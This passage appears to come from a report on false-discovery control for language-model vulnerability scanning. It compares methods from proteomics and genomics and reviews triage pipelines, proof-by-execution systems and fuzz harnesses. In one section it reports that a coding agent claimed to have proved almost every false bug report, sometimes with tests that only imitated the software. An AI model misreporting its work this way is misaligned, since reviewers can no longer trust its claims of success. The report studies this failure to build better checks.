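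A team can test whether decoys score like clean files by scanning a random sample of ordinary files, reviewing those with high scores, and comparing the share of clean files above each cut-off with the share of decoys. A sample of 3,000 files would contain about 30 false alarms at a 1% false positive rate, enough to reveal a tenfold mismatch. That sample is too small to confirm a match at a cut-off that only one clean file in 8,750 passes.

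Small differences in how people build decoys can affect the estimated FDR. Lee, Park and Kim (2021), in *Comparison of false-discovery rates of various decoy databases*, found that some methods misestimate it because the real database contains repeated peptides and the decoy database has a different number of unique ones. Codebases also contain many near-copies of the same file, which a set of distinct decoys would not reproduce.

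Proteomics researchers check decoy methods through entrapment, in which they add extra sequences they know are absent from the sample without telling the software which ones they are. In *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis*, Wen, Freestone and colleagues (2025) used entrapment to test three popular tools for one type of experiment and found that none consistently controlled the FDR. They also reviewed 17 earlier entrapment studies and considered only three valid. A common mistake was to count only the planted sequences as errors, which gives a lower bound on the share of discoveries that are false.

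The same mistake would be serious in code. Suppose a team plants 3,500 safe files among the kernel's 35,000, and two of them appear on a list of 40 findings. The planted files make up 5% of the list, but there are ten times as many real files in which the scanner could make the same mistake. With r as the ratio of planted to real files, Wen and colleagues' estimate is

planted files on the list × (1 + 1/r) / length of the list

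which gives 2 × 11/40, or 55%. With only two planted files on the list, this is a rough figure, but it shows how misleading the 5% is.

Decoys also have to go through every later stage of the analysis. *Rescuing error control in crosslinking mass spectrometry* shows that a filter applied after the search can make the error estimate far too low. Similarly, if a second model rejected decoy functions because nothing in the program calls them, it would remove the decoys but leave the ordinary false alarms, and the error estimate would again be too low. Interpretability researchers can use synthetic variables called knockoffs, or randomized networks, as decoys.

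### When the calibration set no longer matches the target

No published study appears to have used conformal p-values or decoys to control the false discovery rate of a vulnerability scan. Li and colleagues measured that rate by checking warnings afterwards, which gives no guarantee for the next project. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-based Code Generation* (2026) applies conformal prediction to code that models write, not to vulnerability scans. We therefore don't know how badly exchangeability fails in real scans.

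The most obvious risk is scanning a project or programming language that wasn't in the calibration data. Suppose a team calibrates on one project and scans another where clean files are three times as likely to pass the cut-off. A list that should have had 36 real bugs and four false alarms would instead have 12 false alarms, a quarter of the list. Huang and colleagues found a much milder effect when they calibrated on ordinary photographs and tested on artificially brightened ones. The image model's accuracy fell from 73% to as low as 53%, but the FDR rose only to about 11.7%, against a limit of 10%. Brightening a photograph is a smaller change than switching from Python to C, so this result is weak reassurance for code.

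Weighting the calibration files can correct for a new project having a different mix of files. If C files make up 20% of the calibration set but 80% of the new project, each C file in the calibration set counts for more in the p-value. *Almost Controlled* (2026) shows that Benjamini-Hochberg can slightly exceed its FDR limit with these weights. In one constructed example, the FDR is about 10% plus 18.8 percentage points divided by √n, or 10.2% with 8,749 calibration files. A bigger concern is that weighting cannot help if the model gives higher suspicion scores to the new project's C code than to the C code in the calibration set.

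Public patches are risky as decoys because the model may have been trained on them. If it recognizes a function as the fixed version, it will score the decoy lower than unfamiliar clean code, and the p-values will be too small. It might instead associate the function with the vulnerability and score it too high. Fixes that were never public, or that were published after the model's training data ends, avoid both problems. Files that have passed many audits are also poor for calibration, since they may be easier to recognize as safe than the rest of the code.

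A new model version changes the scores, so the old calibration scores no longer apply. The labels are still valid, so the team can rescan the same calibration files for little more than the model fees. It should review any unchecked file that now scores near the top, because the new model may have found a real bug there. Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so it is safer to scan the calibration files in the same batch as the target, with the same prompt and number of runs.

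## How genomics learned to sort long candidate lists

Until around 2005, geneticists looked for the causes of common diseases by testing a few genes that seemed likely to be involved. Then scanning became cheap, and they began to search the whole genome. They test each variant, a place where people's DNA differs, to see whether one version is more common among people with a disease. The field had already published many false findings, and testing a million variants could have produced far more, so geneticists adopted stricter rules for deciding which candidates to believe. Several of these rules also work for files or latents. Others rely on fresh samples of people, or on a null distribution that geneticists understand fairly well, and a codebase provides neither.

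### Hand-picked genes and small samples

By 2013, researchers had tested almost 200 genes for a link with depression, according to *The Genetics of Major Depression*. Their results often disagreed. Pooled analyses of the published studies covered 26 of the genes, and seven had a p-value below 0.05. Chance alone would have produced one or two, so some of the links appeared to be real.

Border and colleagues (2019), in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*, tested the most popular of these ideas on much larger samples. They chose 18 genes that researchers had studied at least ten times in connection with depression, and registered their analysis plan in advance. The samples ranged from 62,138 to 443,264 people, depending on the measure of depression. For 16 of the genes, earlier studies had concentrated on one particular variant. They tested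 each of these variants against seven or eight measures, at a threshold of 0.05/16, or about 0.003. One of the 123 tests was significant, compared with an average of 0.4 expected by chance. None of the 512 tests for a combined effect with trauma or poverty was significant. Five of the seven genes that had looked promising in the pooled analyses were among these 16, and none of their variants was significant in any test. As a group, the 18 genes had no stronger association with depression than other genes.

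Defenders of the earlier work argue that large studies measure depression badly. To test this objection, Border and colleagues simulated a study in which coin tosses decided half of all diagnoses and half of all reports of trauma. Even with that much error, a sample as large as theirs would almost certainly have detected any effect that a study of 1,000 people would find half the time. They also tried to replicate the 16 strongest results from a separate genome-wide study. Three replicated, which was within the range of two to seven they expected for effects so small.

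Earlier studies had found so many effects partly because their samples were tiny. A review of 103 studies of candidate genes and environment, which Border and colleagues cite, found a median sample of 345 people. The strongest variant in a later genome-wide study raises the odds of depression by 4.4%, and a study needs about 34,100 people to detect it 80% of the time at a significance threshold of 0.05. A study of 345 people would detect it 6% of the time. A variant with no effect would pass the same threshold 5% of the time, so a positive result was almost no evidence of a real effect. Yet 65% of the 103 studies reported positive results. Selective publication probably explains much of the excess, since 96% of new findings were significant, compared with 27% of attempts to replicate earlier ones.

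Scanning the likeliest files first raises precision if those files really do contain more bugs, which a team can check by also scanning a random sample of low-ranked files. The geneticists' candidate genes, by contrast, were no more likely than other genes to be linked to the trait being studied. Someone who picks a dozen latents with promising labels and tests them on fifty sentences is repeating the geneticists' error, but can easily fix it by adding more text. A code scan can't add data in this way, because each file contains a fixed amount.

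### The genome-wide threshold

Genome-wide studies count a common variant as significant only if its p-value is below 5×10⁻⁸. This is a Bonferroni correction based on the estimated number of independent tests rather than the number of variants, because nearby variants tend to be inherited together and their test results are correlated. *The Framingham Heart Study 100K SNP genome-wide association study resource* cites an estimate for people of European descent that testing every common variant in a stretch of 500,000 DNA letters is equivalent to 150 independent tests. The genome has about three billion letters, or 6,000 such stretches, which makes 900,000 tests. Rounding up to a million gives 0.05/1,000,000 = 5×10⁻⁸. *Revisiting the genome-wide significance threshold for common variant GWAS* notes that three groups arrived at nearly the same figure by different methods, and that an earlier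 proposal for such a strict threshold was a response to false positives from candidate-gene studies. It also notes that the threshold leaves many true signals undetected.

Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008), in *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans*, estimated the threshold from real British genotypes using permutation. The method works like this:

1. Shuffle the labels that record who has the disease. This breaks any link between the variants and the disease but preserves the correlations among variants.
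2. Test every variant against the shuffled labels and record the smallest p-value.
3. Repeat many times, then choose the threshold that the smallest p-value beats in only 5% of the shuffles.

After extrapolating to a complete set of variants, they got 7.2×10⁻⁸, equivalent to about 700,000 independent tests.

Permutation also works well for latents. A researcher can shuffle the "positive" and "negative" labels among film reviews, test all 32,768 latents and record the smallest p-value, without working out how the latents depend on one another. In a code sweep, nobody knows which files have bugs, so there are no labels to shuffle and the researcher has to estimate the null distribution from clean calibration files.

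The 5×10⁻⁸ threshold does not suit every study, even within genetics. Studies that combine all the rare variants in a gene into one test correct for about 20,000 tests, one per gene, which gives a threshold of 2.5×10⁻⁶. *Estimating Genome-Wide Significance for Whole-Genome Sequencing Studies* advises researchers to simulate how their own study's design affects the threshold.

Researchers still argue for looser thresholds when they start from a short list. *Increased frequency of rare damaging variants in PLIN4* reports a p-value of about 1.0×10⁻⁵ for one gene in a cohort of 154 people with anorexia nervosa. That is four times the threshold for testing 20,000 genes, but it easily passes a correction for the 32 candidates that came from an initial screen of a family. The smaller correction is fair only if the data that produced the short list are left out of the test. The p-value rises to 3.5×10⁻⁵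 in the paper's result for 153 people, which apparently excludes the patient from that family. A team that chooses 32 files because they resemble one with a known bug should likewise leave that file out of the count.

### Replication in a separate sample

A strict threshold protects against chance but not against a flaw in the study. If most of the patients have one ancestry and most of the healthy volunteers another, thousands of variants will differ between the groups without affecting the disease, and a larger sample will only make their p-values smaller. Geneticists therefore expect a second study on different people. According to *Is Replication the Gold Standard for Validating Genome-Wide Association Findings?*, a working group proposed standards for such replications in 2007, and reviewers commonly ask whether a genome-wide study includes one. The second study can use a much looser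 threshold because it tests only the leading candidates. With 37 candidates, the threshold would be 0.05/37, or about 0.0014.

A failed replication is weak evidence against a finding if the second sample is small. *Robust replication of associations across patient-mediated and provider-sourced EHR data* tested established genetic associations in two groups of participants in All of Us, a large American health study. In the group whose medical records came from healthcare providers, 2,940 of 5,469 associations replicated (54%). In the group who had shared their own records, 208 of 3,565 did (6%). The second group was probably too small to detect most of the associations.

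It is better to compare the number of replications with the number expected. *Genome-wide association study of cerebellar volume provides insights into heritable mechanisms* did this for 37 variants. It calculated the probability that each variant would replicate if its effect were real, using the variant's estimated effect and the precision of the second sample. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of replications. If each of the 37 had a 50% chance, 18 replications would be consistent with all 37 being real.

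Researchers can retest a finding about a latent on new text, preferably from a different source, which can expose a latent that responds to some quirk of the first dataset. They can't retest a reported bug on a fresh sample in the same way. Running the model again on the same file catches random errors but repeats systematic ones, like retesting the same blood sample in the same machine. Other codebases can show whether the scanner is generally reliable, but they can't confirm a particular bug. However, a reviewer can often prove the bug by running the program, which is better evidence than a second sample would provide.

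### Grouping linked variants

When a variant affects a disease, its linked neighbours usually show an association too, so one real signal can put dozens of variants on the list. Geneticists take the variant with the smallest p-value, group it with all nearby variants that correlate strongly with it, repeat this with the rest, and then count the groups instead of individual variants.

Suppose a genome scan reports 310 variants. Ten real signals account for 30 variants each, and the other ten variants are isolated errors. About 3% of the variants are false, but if each signal and each isolated error counts as one group, half of the 20 groups are false. A procedure that controls the false discovery rate for variants can therefore leave a high error rate among the groups that researchers follow up.

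The top variant in a group is not necessarily the cause. Richards, Aziz and colleagues (2015), in *Standards and Guidelines for the Interpretation of Sequence Variants*, warn that when a variant is inherited along with a disease through several generations of a family, this is evidence about the region of DNA and not the specific variant, because the cause may be another variant linked to it.

Researchers can group latents in the same way, by measuring how strongly their activations correlate. The latent with the strongest association may merely correlate with the one that affects the model's behaviour. Files have no stable pattern of linkage, so a team has to group candidates by the cause given in each report.

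A cluster of candidates can also be a sign of a shared error. MacArthur, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2012), in *A Systematic Survey of Loss-of-Function Variants in Human Protein-Coding Genes*, found ten variants that seemed to disrupt the gene CDC27, all of them false. An inactive copy of the gene was missing from the reference sequence, so the software had attributed the copy's DNA to the working gene. Most genes with three or more such candidates contained systematic errors, although one had four that survived every check. If a scanner reports ten flaws in one file, a reviewer should first look for a single error that could explain them all.

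### The winner's curse

Effects that only just pass a threshold tend to be overestimates. Suppose a variant really adds 4 mm to a person's height, and a study estimates this with a standard error of 1 mm. To pass the 5×10⁻⁸ threshold, the estimate has to be at least 5.45 mm. About 7% of studies would get such an estimate, and their average would be 5.9 mm, almost 50% too high. Geneticists call this the winner's curse. The bias is tiny for strong effects. A variant that really adds 8 mm would pass in over 99% of studies, with an average estimate of 8.02 mm.

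*The projack* gives a real example from psoriasis. The first study compared 1,350 patients with 1,400 healthy people at 480,000 variants. A follow-up then tested ten of the top variants in 5,000 patients and 5,000 healthy people, and all ten had weaker effects. The largest initial effect shrank comparatively little.

The curse can make a true finding look false. If researchers believe the 5.9 mm estimate, they will choose a second sample just large enough to detect an effect of that size 80% of the time. Because the real effect is 4 mm, the replication will succeed only 48% of the time. Palmer and Pe'er (2017), in *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability*, examined 100 published studies, using a statistical correction to lower the estimates, and found that the curse was a major reason for failed replications. *Power, false discovery rate and Winner's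 Curse in eQTL studies* cautions that such corrections can overcorrect, especially in small samples. Estimating the effect again on fresh data avoids the problem.

For latents, this means researchers should measure the strength of an association on text they did not use to select the latent. A bug's severity can be overestimated in the same way, though its existence cannot, because a bug is either present or absent. If a model rates the severity of thousands of bugs with some random error, many of the bugs it rates critical will have been rated too high by chance. Reviewers would lower some of those ratings even if the model had no general tendency to exaggerate.

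A scanner can also outscore others by luck. Suppose a team tries ten prompts on 50 known bugs, and every prompt has a true recall of 70%. If the prompts' results are independent, the best of the ten will appear to have a recall of about 80%.

### Why dramatic results are often errors

A loss-of-function variant disables a gene. Earlier studies had suggested that healthy people carry between 200 and 800 of them, which seemed surprisingly many. MacArthur and colleagues collected 2,951 candidates from 185 human genomes and tried to eliminate the errors. They looked for signs of misread DNA, retested 1,877 candidates with a different technology, and had experts re-examine 786 by hand. Only 1,285 (43.5%) remained. About 25% of the candidates they examined were likely errors in reading the DNA or locating it in the genome, 27% came from mistakes in the reference genome or in the description of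 the gene, and 11% were real variants that probably did not disable the gene. Some candidates belonged to more than one of these groups.

A low base rate explains this. People with a disabled essential gene tend to have fewer surviving children, so natural selection keeps such variants rare, but sequencing errors are about as common in essential genes as anywhere else. Suppose the machine misreads one site in 100,000. If one site in 1,000 has a true variant, about 1% of apparent variants are errors, but that share rises to 91% if selection has reduced true variants to one site in a million. As expected, MacArthur and colleagues' filters removed more candidates from the genes that people most need.

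The list for one person whose genome was studied in detail was even worse than the combined list, shrinking from 654 candidates to 97, or 15%. Many of the errors were systematic, so they recurred in each person's list but counted only once in the combined list. Likewise, a scanner that makes the same mistake in every project will have a higher share of errors in each maintainer's list than in a combined list of distinct claims.

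Some candidates were harmless because of something nearby, such as a second variant that cancelled the first. Similarly, a function that lacks a check can be safe because its caller already performs that check. Passing the filters also did not prove that a variant had an effect. Cells often destroy the message from a broken gene copy, but only 7 of the 28 variants expected to trigger this showed clear evidence of it.

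Serious flaws should be rare in widely used programs, much as selection keeps harmful variants rare, because developers and attackers have searched those programs for years. A report of one therefore needs strong evidence. The comparison is imperfect because selection acts on a harmful variant whether or not anyone notices it, while a bug that nobody triggers can survive for decades. Anthropic's figures for May also show little sign that this rarity makes severe reports false more often. Reviewers judged candidates rated high or critical valid about as often as the rest, but they often lowered the rating. A report of a severe bug may therefore be more likely to overstate the severity of a real bug than to describe one that doesn't exist.

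### Evidence tiers and "uncertain significance"

A laboratory that finds a rare variant in a patient has to tell a doctor what it means. Richards and colleagues recommend five categories: pathogenic (disease-causing), likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign and benign. "Likely" means more than 90% certain, a figure they call arbitrary. They grade each piece of evidence by strength. For example, finding a variant in a child with a disease but in neither parent is strong evidence that the variant is pathogenic, and its absence from large population databases is moderate evidence. Together, these two findings make a variant "likely pathogenic". If the evidence is insufficient or contradictory, the variant stays in the uncertain category.

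Agreement among several prediction programs counts as only one piece of supporting evidence, the weakest kind, because the programs rely on similar data. The same rule makes sense for language models that flag the same file, since their errors are often correlated too.

The 2015 group rejected a points system because it thought numbers would imply more knowledge than geneticists had, but laboratories have since moved towards one. *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification* (Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues) describes a trial of new standards based on points and Bayes' rule. In the version that the Mayo Foundation (2026) teaches, supporting evidence is worth 1 point, moderate 2, strong 4 and very strong 8, and evidence that a variant is benign subtracts points.

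The uncertain category covers probabilities from 10% to 90%, and 6 points is the minimum for "likely pathogenic". If 0 points means 10% and 6 points means 90%, then six points raise the odds from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81. Each point therefore multiplies the odds by about 2.08. The same points mean something very different in the kernel, where the odds that a file has a bug start at 1 to 999:

| Category | Points | Probability if the base rate is 10% | If it is 0.1% |
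|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogenic | 10 or more | 99.4% or more | 60% or more |
| Likely pathogenic | 6 to 9 | 90% to 99% | 7.5% to 42% |
| Uncertain | 0 to 5 | 10% to 81% | 0.1% to 4% |
| Likely benign | −5 to −1 | 0.3% to 5% | below 0.05% |
| Benign | −6 or less | 0.14% or less | below 0.002% |

A kernel file would need 13 points to be 90% likely to have a bug. A team can use the same categories, but it has to set the boundaries using its own base rate.

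*Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance* (Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting uncertain variants to patients whose symptoms fit the gene, but generally not to healthy people who are only being screened. A sweep of a codebase resembles screening because it doesn't start from a known fault. An uncertain candidate deserves more attention if the team is investigating a crash in that part of the program.

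Uncertain results also create work. About a third of reports from tests of many genes include at least one uncertain variant, according to Mighton and colleagues, and 75% to 95% of the variants that laboratories later reclassify move towards benign. Some laboratories therefore split the uncertain category into low, middle and high groups. One leaves the low group out of its reports on hereditary cancer, and another reports only the high group when it screens a population. A team with more candidates than its reviewers can check could do the same, keeping the low group on file in case a better test becomes available.

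A genetic variant may stay uncertain for years, until other families with the same variant are found. An uncertain bug can often move to the top category in an afternoon if someone triggers it. Failing to trigger it is weaker evidence, because the reviewer may not have found the right input. Claims about latents are more like claims about variants, since no single demonstration establishes what a latent represents.

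## Sorting candidate vulnerabilities in stages

Triggering a bug removes most of the doubt about it, but writing a test that does so takes far more work than reading a file. Teams therefore usually attempt it only on candidates that have survived cheaper checks. A typical pipeline works like this:

1. A cheap model scans every file and lists candidates.
2. A second reader, usually another call to a model, looks for reasons to reject each candidate.
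3. A model or program searches the rest of the code for evidence, such as a check in a calling function that makes the candidate harmless.
4. An agent writes a test that should trigger the fault, and a separate checker runs the test again.
5. A person reviews what is left.

Many systems combine the second reading with the search for evidence.

### The kernel list, stage by stage

A single scan of the kernel flags 24.5 of the 35 buggy files and 350 clean ones. Suppose the second reading, with access to the rest of the code, keeps 90% of the real bugs and 20% of the false alarms. Execution then keeps 60% of the remaining real bugs and 1% of the remaining false alarms.

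| After | Real bugs | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan | 24.5 | 350 | 6.5% | 70% |
| Second reading | 22.1 | 70 | 24% | 63% |
| Execution | 13.2 | 0.7 | 95% | 38% |

Each stage, including the first flag, multiplies the odds that a passing candidate is real. Here, factors of 70, 4.5 and 60 turn odds of 1 to 999 into about 19 to 1. Recall is the product of the shares of real bugs that each stage keeps, so adding a stage can lower recall but not raise it.

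A team has to measure these shares on the candidates that reach each stage. A false alarm that has already fooled two readers is probably harder to recognise than an average one, so multiplying rates from separate tests will tend to overstate the final precision.

Execution leaves about 78 candidates without a proof, of which 8.8 are real. This 11% precision is still better than the original list's 6.5%. Of the 282 candidates that the second reading rejected, fewer than 0.9% are real. With the costs used earlier for missed flaws, a candidate is worth reviewing if its chance of being real is above about 0.9%. The team should therefore review the unproven candidates too, after the proven ones, and can just about justify skipping the rejected ones. This takes 92 hours instead of 374 and keeps recall at 63%.

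### AISLE's scan of FreeBSD

Fort, the chief scientist of the security company AISLE, scanned FreeBSD with a pipeline that had no execution stage. The scanner, nano-analyzer, is a single Python program that sends each file through a series of calls to the small model gpt-5.4-nano. The model first writes a briefing on what the file does and where untrusted input enters. In a second call, it uses the briefing to look for bugs, with prompts tuned to memory errors in C and C++. It then reviews each finding sceptically over several rounds of triage, during which it can search the whole codebase for text. In a last call, it decides whether to keep the finding.

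The scan covered 7.5 million lines in ten hours, and the whole weekend's work cost less than $100. Hundreds of findings remained after triage. Fort ranked them by the scanner's confidence and used coding assistants to examine the top 30 to 40. Several were real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one in the network file system code, and FreeBSD's security team was investigating another, a memory error about 26 years old.

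These results show that a very cheap scan can put real bugs near the top of a list short enough to review. But the scanner's recall is unknown. Its precision is also unknown, because Fort does not say how many of the 30 to 40 were real, and the rest of the hundreds got no such review.

Fort also tested the scanner on one FreeBSD file with a vulnerability that Mythos Preview had found. Six models scanned the vulnerable and patched versions three times each. They reported the vulnerability in 13 of 18 runs on the vulnerable version and in one of 18 on the patched version. However, a run on the patched version that didn't report this vulnerability would count as correct even if it raised five other false alarms in the file's 1,653 lines. Three runs per model are also very few. A model that finds the bug 40% of the time would find it in all three runs in about one test in 16.

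The choice of bugs also matters. Fort tried the scanner on 15 vulnerabilities that AISLE had found in the encryption library OpenSSL. It detected only a handful reliably, and the detailed results are for the one it detected most reliably.

### Isolated functions and whole files

In AISLE's earlier test, Fort showed each model only the relevant function and some background on where its input came from, and the model answered in a single call. The models raised false alarms in 12 of 18 runs on the patched version.

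For the three models that took part in both tests, detections fell from nine out of nine to six with the full scanner, and false alarms fell from four out of nine to one. These drops are consistent with triage removing false alarms along with some real bugs. But the later test also used a longer piece of code and ignored unrelated false alarms, so triage may not explain the whole difference.

A commenter in the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* objected that isolating the code turns a search through a haystack into "distinguishing a needle from a single straw". Fort acknowledges that these results are an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan.

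Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested five models on the same FreeBSD vulnerability and on an older one in OpenBSD, with eight runs per model on each bug. The prompt asked only for the vulnerability in the file. Of 80 runs on whole files, only three named the right function as their main finding, and another 18 mentioned it as a secondary one. The models did far better when they saw only the relevant function, though Gemini 3.1 Pro still missed the OpenBSD bug in all eight runs. In one run, DeepSeek described every part of that bug but concluded that the code was safe.

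The results for the FreeBSD vulnerability compare as follows:

| Test | Code shown | What counts as a detection | Detections | False alarms on patched code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISLE, earlier test | One function, with background | The run reports the bug | 18 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| AISLE, nano-analyzer | Whole file, with a briefing | Any surviving finding matches the bug | 13 of 18 | 1 of 18 (same bug only) |
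| Semgrep | Whole file | The main finding is in the right function | 2 of 40 | Not tested |
| Semgrep | One function | The main finding is in the right function | At least 31 of 40 | Not tested |

Given the whole file, GPT-5.4 found the bug in all three of AISLE's runs but in only two of Semgrep's eight. AISLE's scanner had a briefing and specialised prompts and could report several findings per file. Semgrep gave no credit for a real bug that a run listed second, although a triage stage would have examined it too. Semgrep's low figure therefore shows how badly a plain prompt works but is little evidence about a tuned pipeline.

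False alarms can add up when a model checks a file one function at a time, and neither company measured this effect. If a model wrongly flags 1% of clean functions, it will raise at least one false alarm in 18% of files with 20 clean functions. Semgrep recommends using fixed rules to select suspicious code before a model reads it. This would reduce the number of functions to scan, but the experiment does not show how often rules would have selected the right function, because the models were given it. In the Pillow scan described earlier, the rules and filters kept only five of 21 vulnerabilities.

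Both companies reached conclusions that suit their products. AISLE, whose system can use any developer's models, concludes that the system matters more than the model. Semgrep, which sells a rule-based scanner, concludes that models work better after rules have narrowed the search. Both published their materials, so others can repeat the tests. The results are also compatible, since in both cases models identified the bug much more often when something had first pointed them to it.

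### Where false alarms come from

A second reader needs to know which mistakes to look for. Li and colleagues studied scanners on whole projects and sorted 5,896 false alarms by cause. In 63% of them, the tool had misclassified harmless code as relevant to security, for example by treating an ordinary variable as a pointer to newly allocated memory. In 15%, it had not followed the data or the program's behaviour far enough into other functions or files. In another 9%, it had missed something that made the code safe, such as a check or a later cleanup step.

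The 63% needs some caution. The study gave each false alarm only one cause and considered misread code first, so that category includes alarms that also had other causes. The tool IRIS, running on GPT-4, produced almost a third of the false alarms, and misread code caused 88% of them. Without IRIS, the overall share falls to 52%. For the coding agent Claude Code, misread code accounted for 42% of false alarms, missing context for 19% and overlooked safeguards for 18%. Codex assigned most of the causes, and its labels were right in 88% of the cases that people checked.

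Searching the rest of the code can correct many of these errors. In one example, Claude Code reported that a function in the Linux kernel returned without releasing some memory, but the function that called it released the memory whenever this happened. In another, a model treated two versions of a function in the text editor Vim as if they ran one after the other, but they are for different operating systems, and no single build contains both.

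A single wrong assumption can also produce thousands of candidates. The rule-based tool CodeQL gave 6,345 warnings about one multimedia project, and 4,827 of them were about callers that don't check whether a function's result is valid. The callers skip this check because the project's functions guarantee a valid result. A reviewer who confirms that guarantee once can dismiss all 4,827 warnings.

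Some agents may raise fewer false alarms because they search more. On C and C++ projects, 9% of Codex's warnings were false, compared with 74% of Claude Code's. Codex used its tools about 32 times for each warning it reported, and Claude Code about 21 times. The two agents also ran on different models, so the extra searching may not be the main reason.

### When a model decides what to reject

One execution that triggers a fault is enough to confirm a bug. Rejecting a candidate is harder to justify, because it requires that no possible execution triggers the fault. A model can give a plausible reason for rejecting a candidate and still be wrong.

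Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, tested several ways of filtering 200 warnings that conventional tools had raised about Android kernel drivers. Forty were confirmed bugs and 160 were false alarms. BugLens, a filtering system built on a language model, and Codex both let the model make the decision. The study's own system, EVIDENT, rejects a warning only if a program-analysis tool can rule out the error:

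1. The model writes a harness, a small program that sets up the conditions in which a piece of code runs.
2. The harness leaves every relevant number free to take any value its type allows, so that the model cannot exclude dangerous inputs.
3. Automatic checks confirm that nothing narrows those inputs before the driver code starts and that the analysis reaches the suspicious operation by the reported route.
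4. The analysis tool considers all the possible values without running the program. EVIDENT rejects the warning only if the tool shows that the error cannot occur in the harness.

With GPT-5.5 as the model, the results were:

| Method | False alarms removed (of 160) | Real bugs removed (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| BugLens | 127 | 14 |
| Codex | 124 | 18 |
| Codex, told to avoid missing bugs | 123 | 11 |
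| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 |
| EVIDENT, but the model chooses inputs and nothing checks the harness | 116 | 9 |
| EVIDENT, but the model makes the final decision | 98 | 4 |

EVIDENT had the lowest overall accuracy of the four complete systems because it kept more false alarms. Accuracy is a poor measure here, since it treats discarding a real bug and reviewing a false alarm as equally bad. At the rates in the table, filtering the kernel list with BugLens would leave about 16 real bugs and 72 false alarms, while EVIDENT would leave all 24.5 real bugs and 127 false alarms. EVIDENT would take about 63 more hours of review and keep 8.6 more real bugs, or about seven extra hours per additional bug.

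The last two rows show why the restrictions matter. When the model chose the inputs, it often picked ranges that were reasonable in normal use but excluded the values that triggered the bug. When it made the final decision with access to the analysis tool's results, it discarded four real bugs and also discarded fewer false alarms than the tool did alone.

EVIDENT also removed no real bugs with three other models, though with those it removed only 78 to 98 false alarms. It could still reject some real bugs, since a filter that wrongly rejects 7% of them would have about a 5% chance of rejecting none out of 40. In addition, 39 of these 40 bugs came from the same detection tool. EVIDENT also needs a warning that gives the exact places where the untrusted data enters and the error occurs, which a language model's report may not include.

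In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off at the Chinese technology company Tencent. They used 433 warnings from the company's own scanner, 328 of them false. With a plain prompt, Claude Opus 4 kept 83% of the real bugs but also 74% of the false alarms, so its answers barely helped separate the two. A method that combined models with an analysis of possible execution paths removed between 94% and 98% of the false alarms, depending on the model. This saves a great deal of work, because Tencent's developers spend 10 to 20 minutes on each warning, but the method also discarded between 12% and 25% of the real bugs.

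### Proof by execution

A crash is better evidence of a bug than agreement among models, because the models may share a mistake, while a crash depends on what the program does. Anyone can also rerun the test that caused the crash without trusting the model that wrote it. Programmers can make crashes more informative with a sanitizer, which is code the compiler adds to detect memory misuse and stop the program when it happens. For other bugs, a test can compare the program's output with its documented behavior. Tests can also measure speed. In one test, a fault in Firefox made a simple operation take 165 milliseconds instead of 5.

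That test came from *AnyPoC* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a system that divides the work of turning bug reports into working tests among several agents. One checks the report against the source code and can reject it at once. Another writes a test, runs it and saves the results. A third, which cannot see the second agent's reasoning, runs the test in a fresh copy of the software. It accepts the test only if the expected signal appears again and the situation is realistic.

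The separate check matters because an agent asked to prove a bug will usually claim success. Zhao and colleagues gave agents 96 true reports and 96 false ones. Claude Code on its own produced a supposed proof for 94 of the true reports and 92 of the false ones, so its claim of success was almost no evidence that a bug was real. Some of the tests it offered as proof only imitated the software in a separate program, and others failed for reasons unrelated to the bug.

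AnyPoC did much better. It produced valid tests for 62 of the true reports with Claude and 61 with Codex, or about 64%. It accepted 14 of the false reports with Claude (15%) and four with Codex (4%). These rates include AnyPoC's own second reading, so they apply to the kernel's whole list of 374 candidates. They would give a precision of 24% with Claude and 52% with Codex, far below the 95% in the example. Real performance could be worse, because AnyPoC had already rejected half of the false reports in the test. A team should therefore treat the example's 1% as a goal and measure its own rate.

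Even so, the system made a very noisy list manageable. A simple model-based scanner produced about 2,700 candidates in 12 large programs, and three of the researchers used AnyPoC to reduce them to 121 new bugs. Developers had confirmed 108 of these and fixed 92. AnyPoC cost $2.60 to $5 per report, so running it on all 374 kernel candidates would cost at most about $1,900.

Execution misses some real bugs. The fault may need particular hardware, an unusual configuration or two events at nearly the same moment. A missing permission check may cause no crash, so a test can reveal it only if someone has stated who should have access. The agent may also fail to find the right input. With Claude, AnyPoC proved 38 of the 48 true bugs that its own scanner had reported but only 24 of the 48 that people had reported. The share of real bugs that execution confirms therefore depends on the kind of bug.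 Semgrep warns that teams will discard real vulnerabilities if they accept only findings with a working proof.

### When the test itself is faulty

A crash proves that something went wrong, but the fault may be in the test. This is common with libraries, which cannot run on their own and need a harness to call their functions. Fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs to make it fail, relies on such harnesses.

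*Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) reports that harnesses written by a language model produced 15 real findings and 43 false crashes. Many of the false crashes occurred because the harness called an internal function before the library was ready or passed it arguments that no valid program would use. A team that treated every crash as a real finding would have had a precision of 26%.

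Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, propose four requirements for a harness:

- It must have no bugs of its own. If it crashes although the same library calls would work in a fresh process, the harness is at fault.
- It must follow the library's rules, such as calling functions in the right order.
- It must respect the security boundary. A crash counts only if a program could also cause it through the library's public functions.
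- It must reach the code it is supposed to test, through a function that handles outside input.

QuartetFuzz has a model write a fuzzing harness and then try to break it before fuzzing begins. These checks caught 58 crashes that faulty harnesses had caused. The system led to 42 bug reports. Developers confirmed or fixed 29 of them and rejected two as false. The other 11 had no final verdict, so the share of false reports could be anywhere from 5% to 31%. Two of QuartetFuzz's authors work at AISLE.

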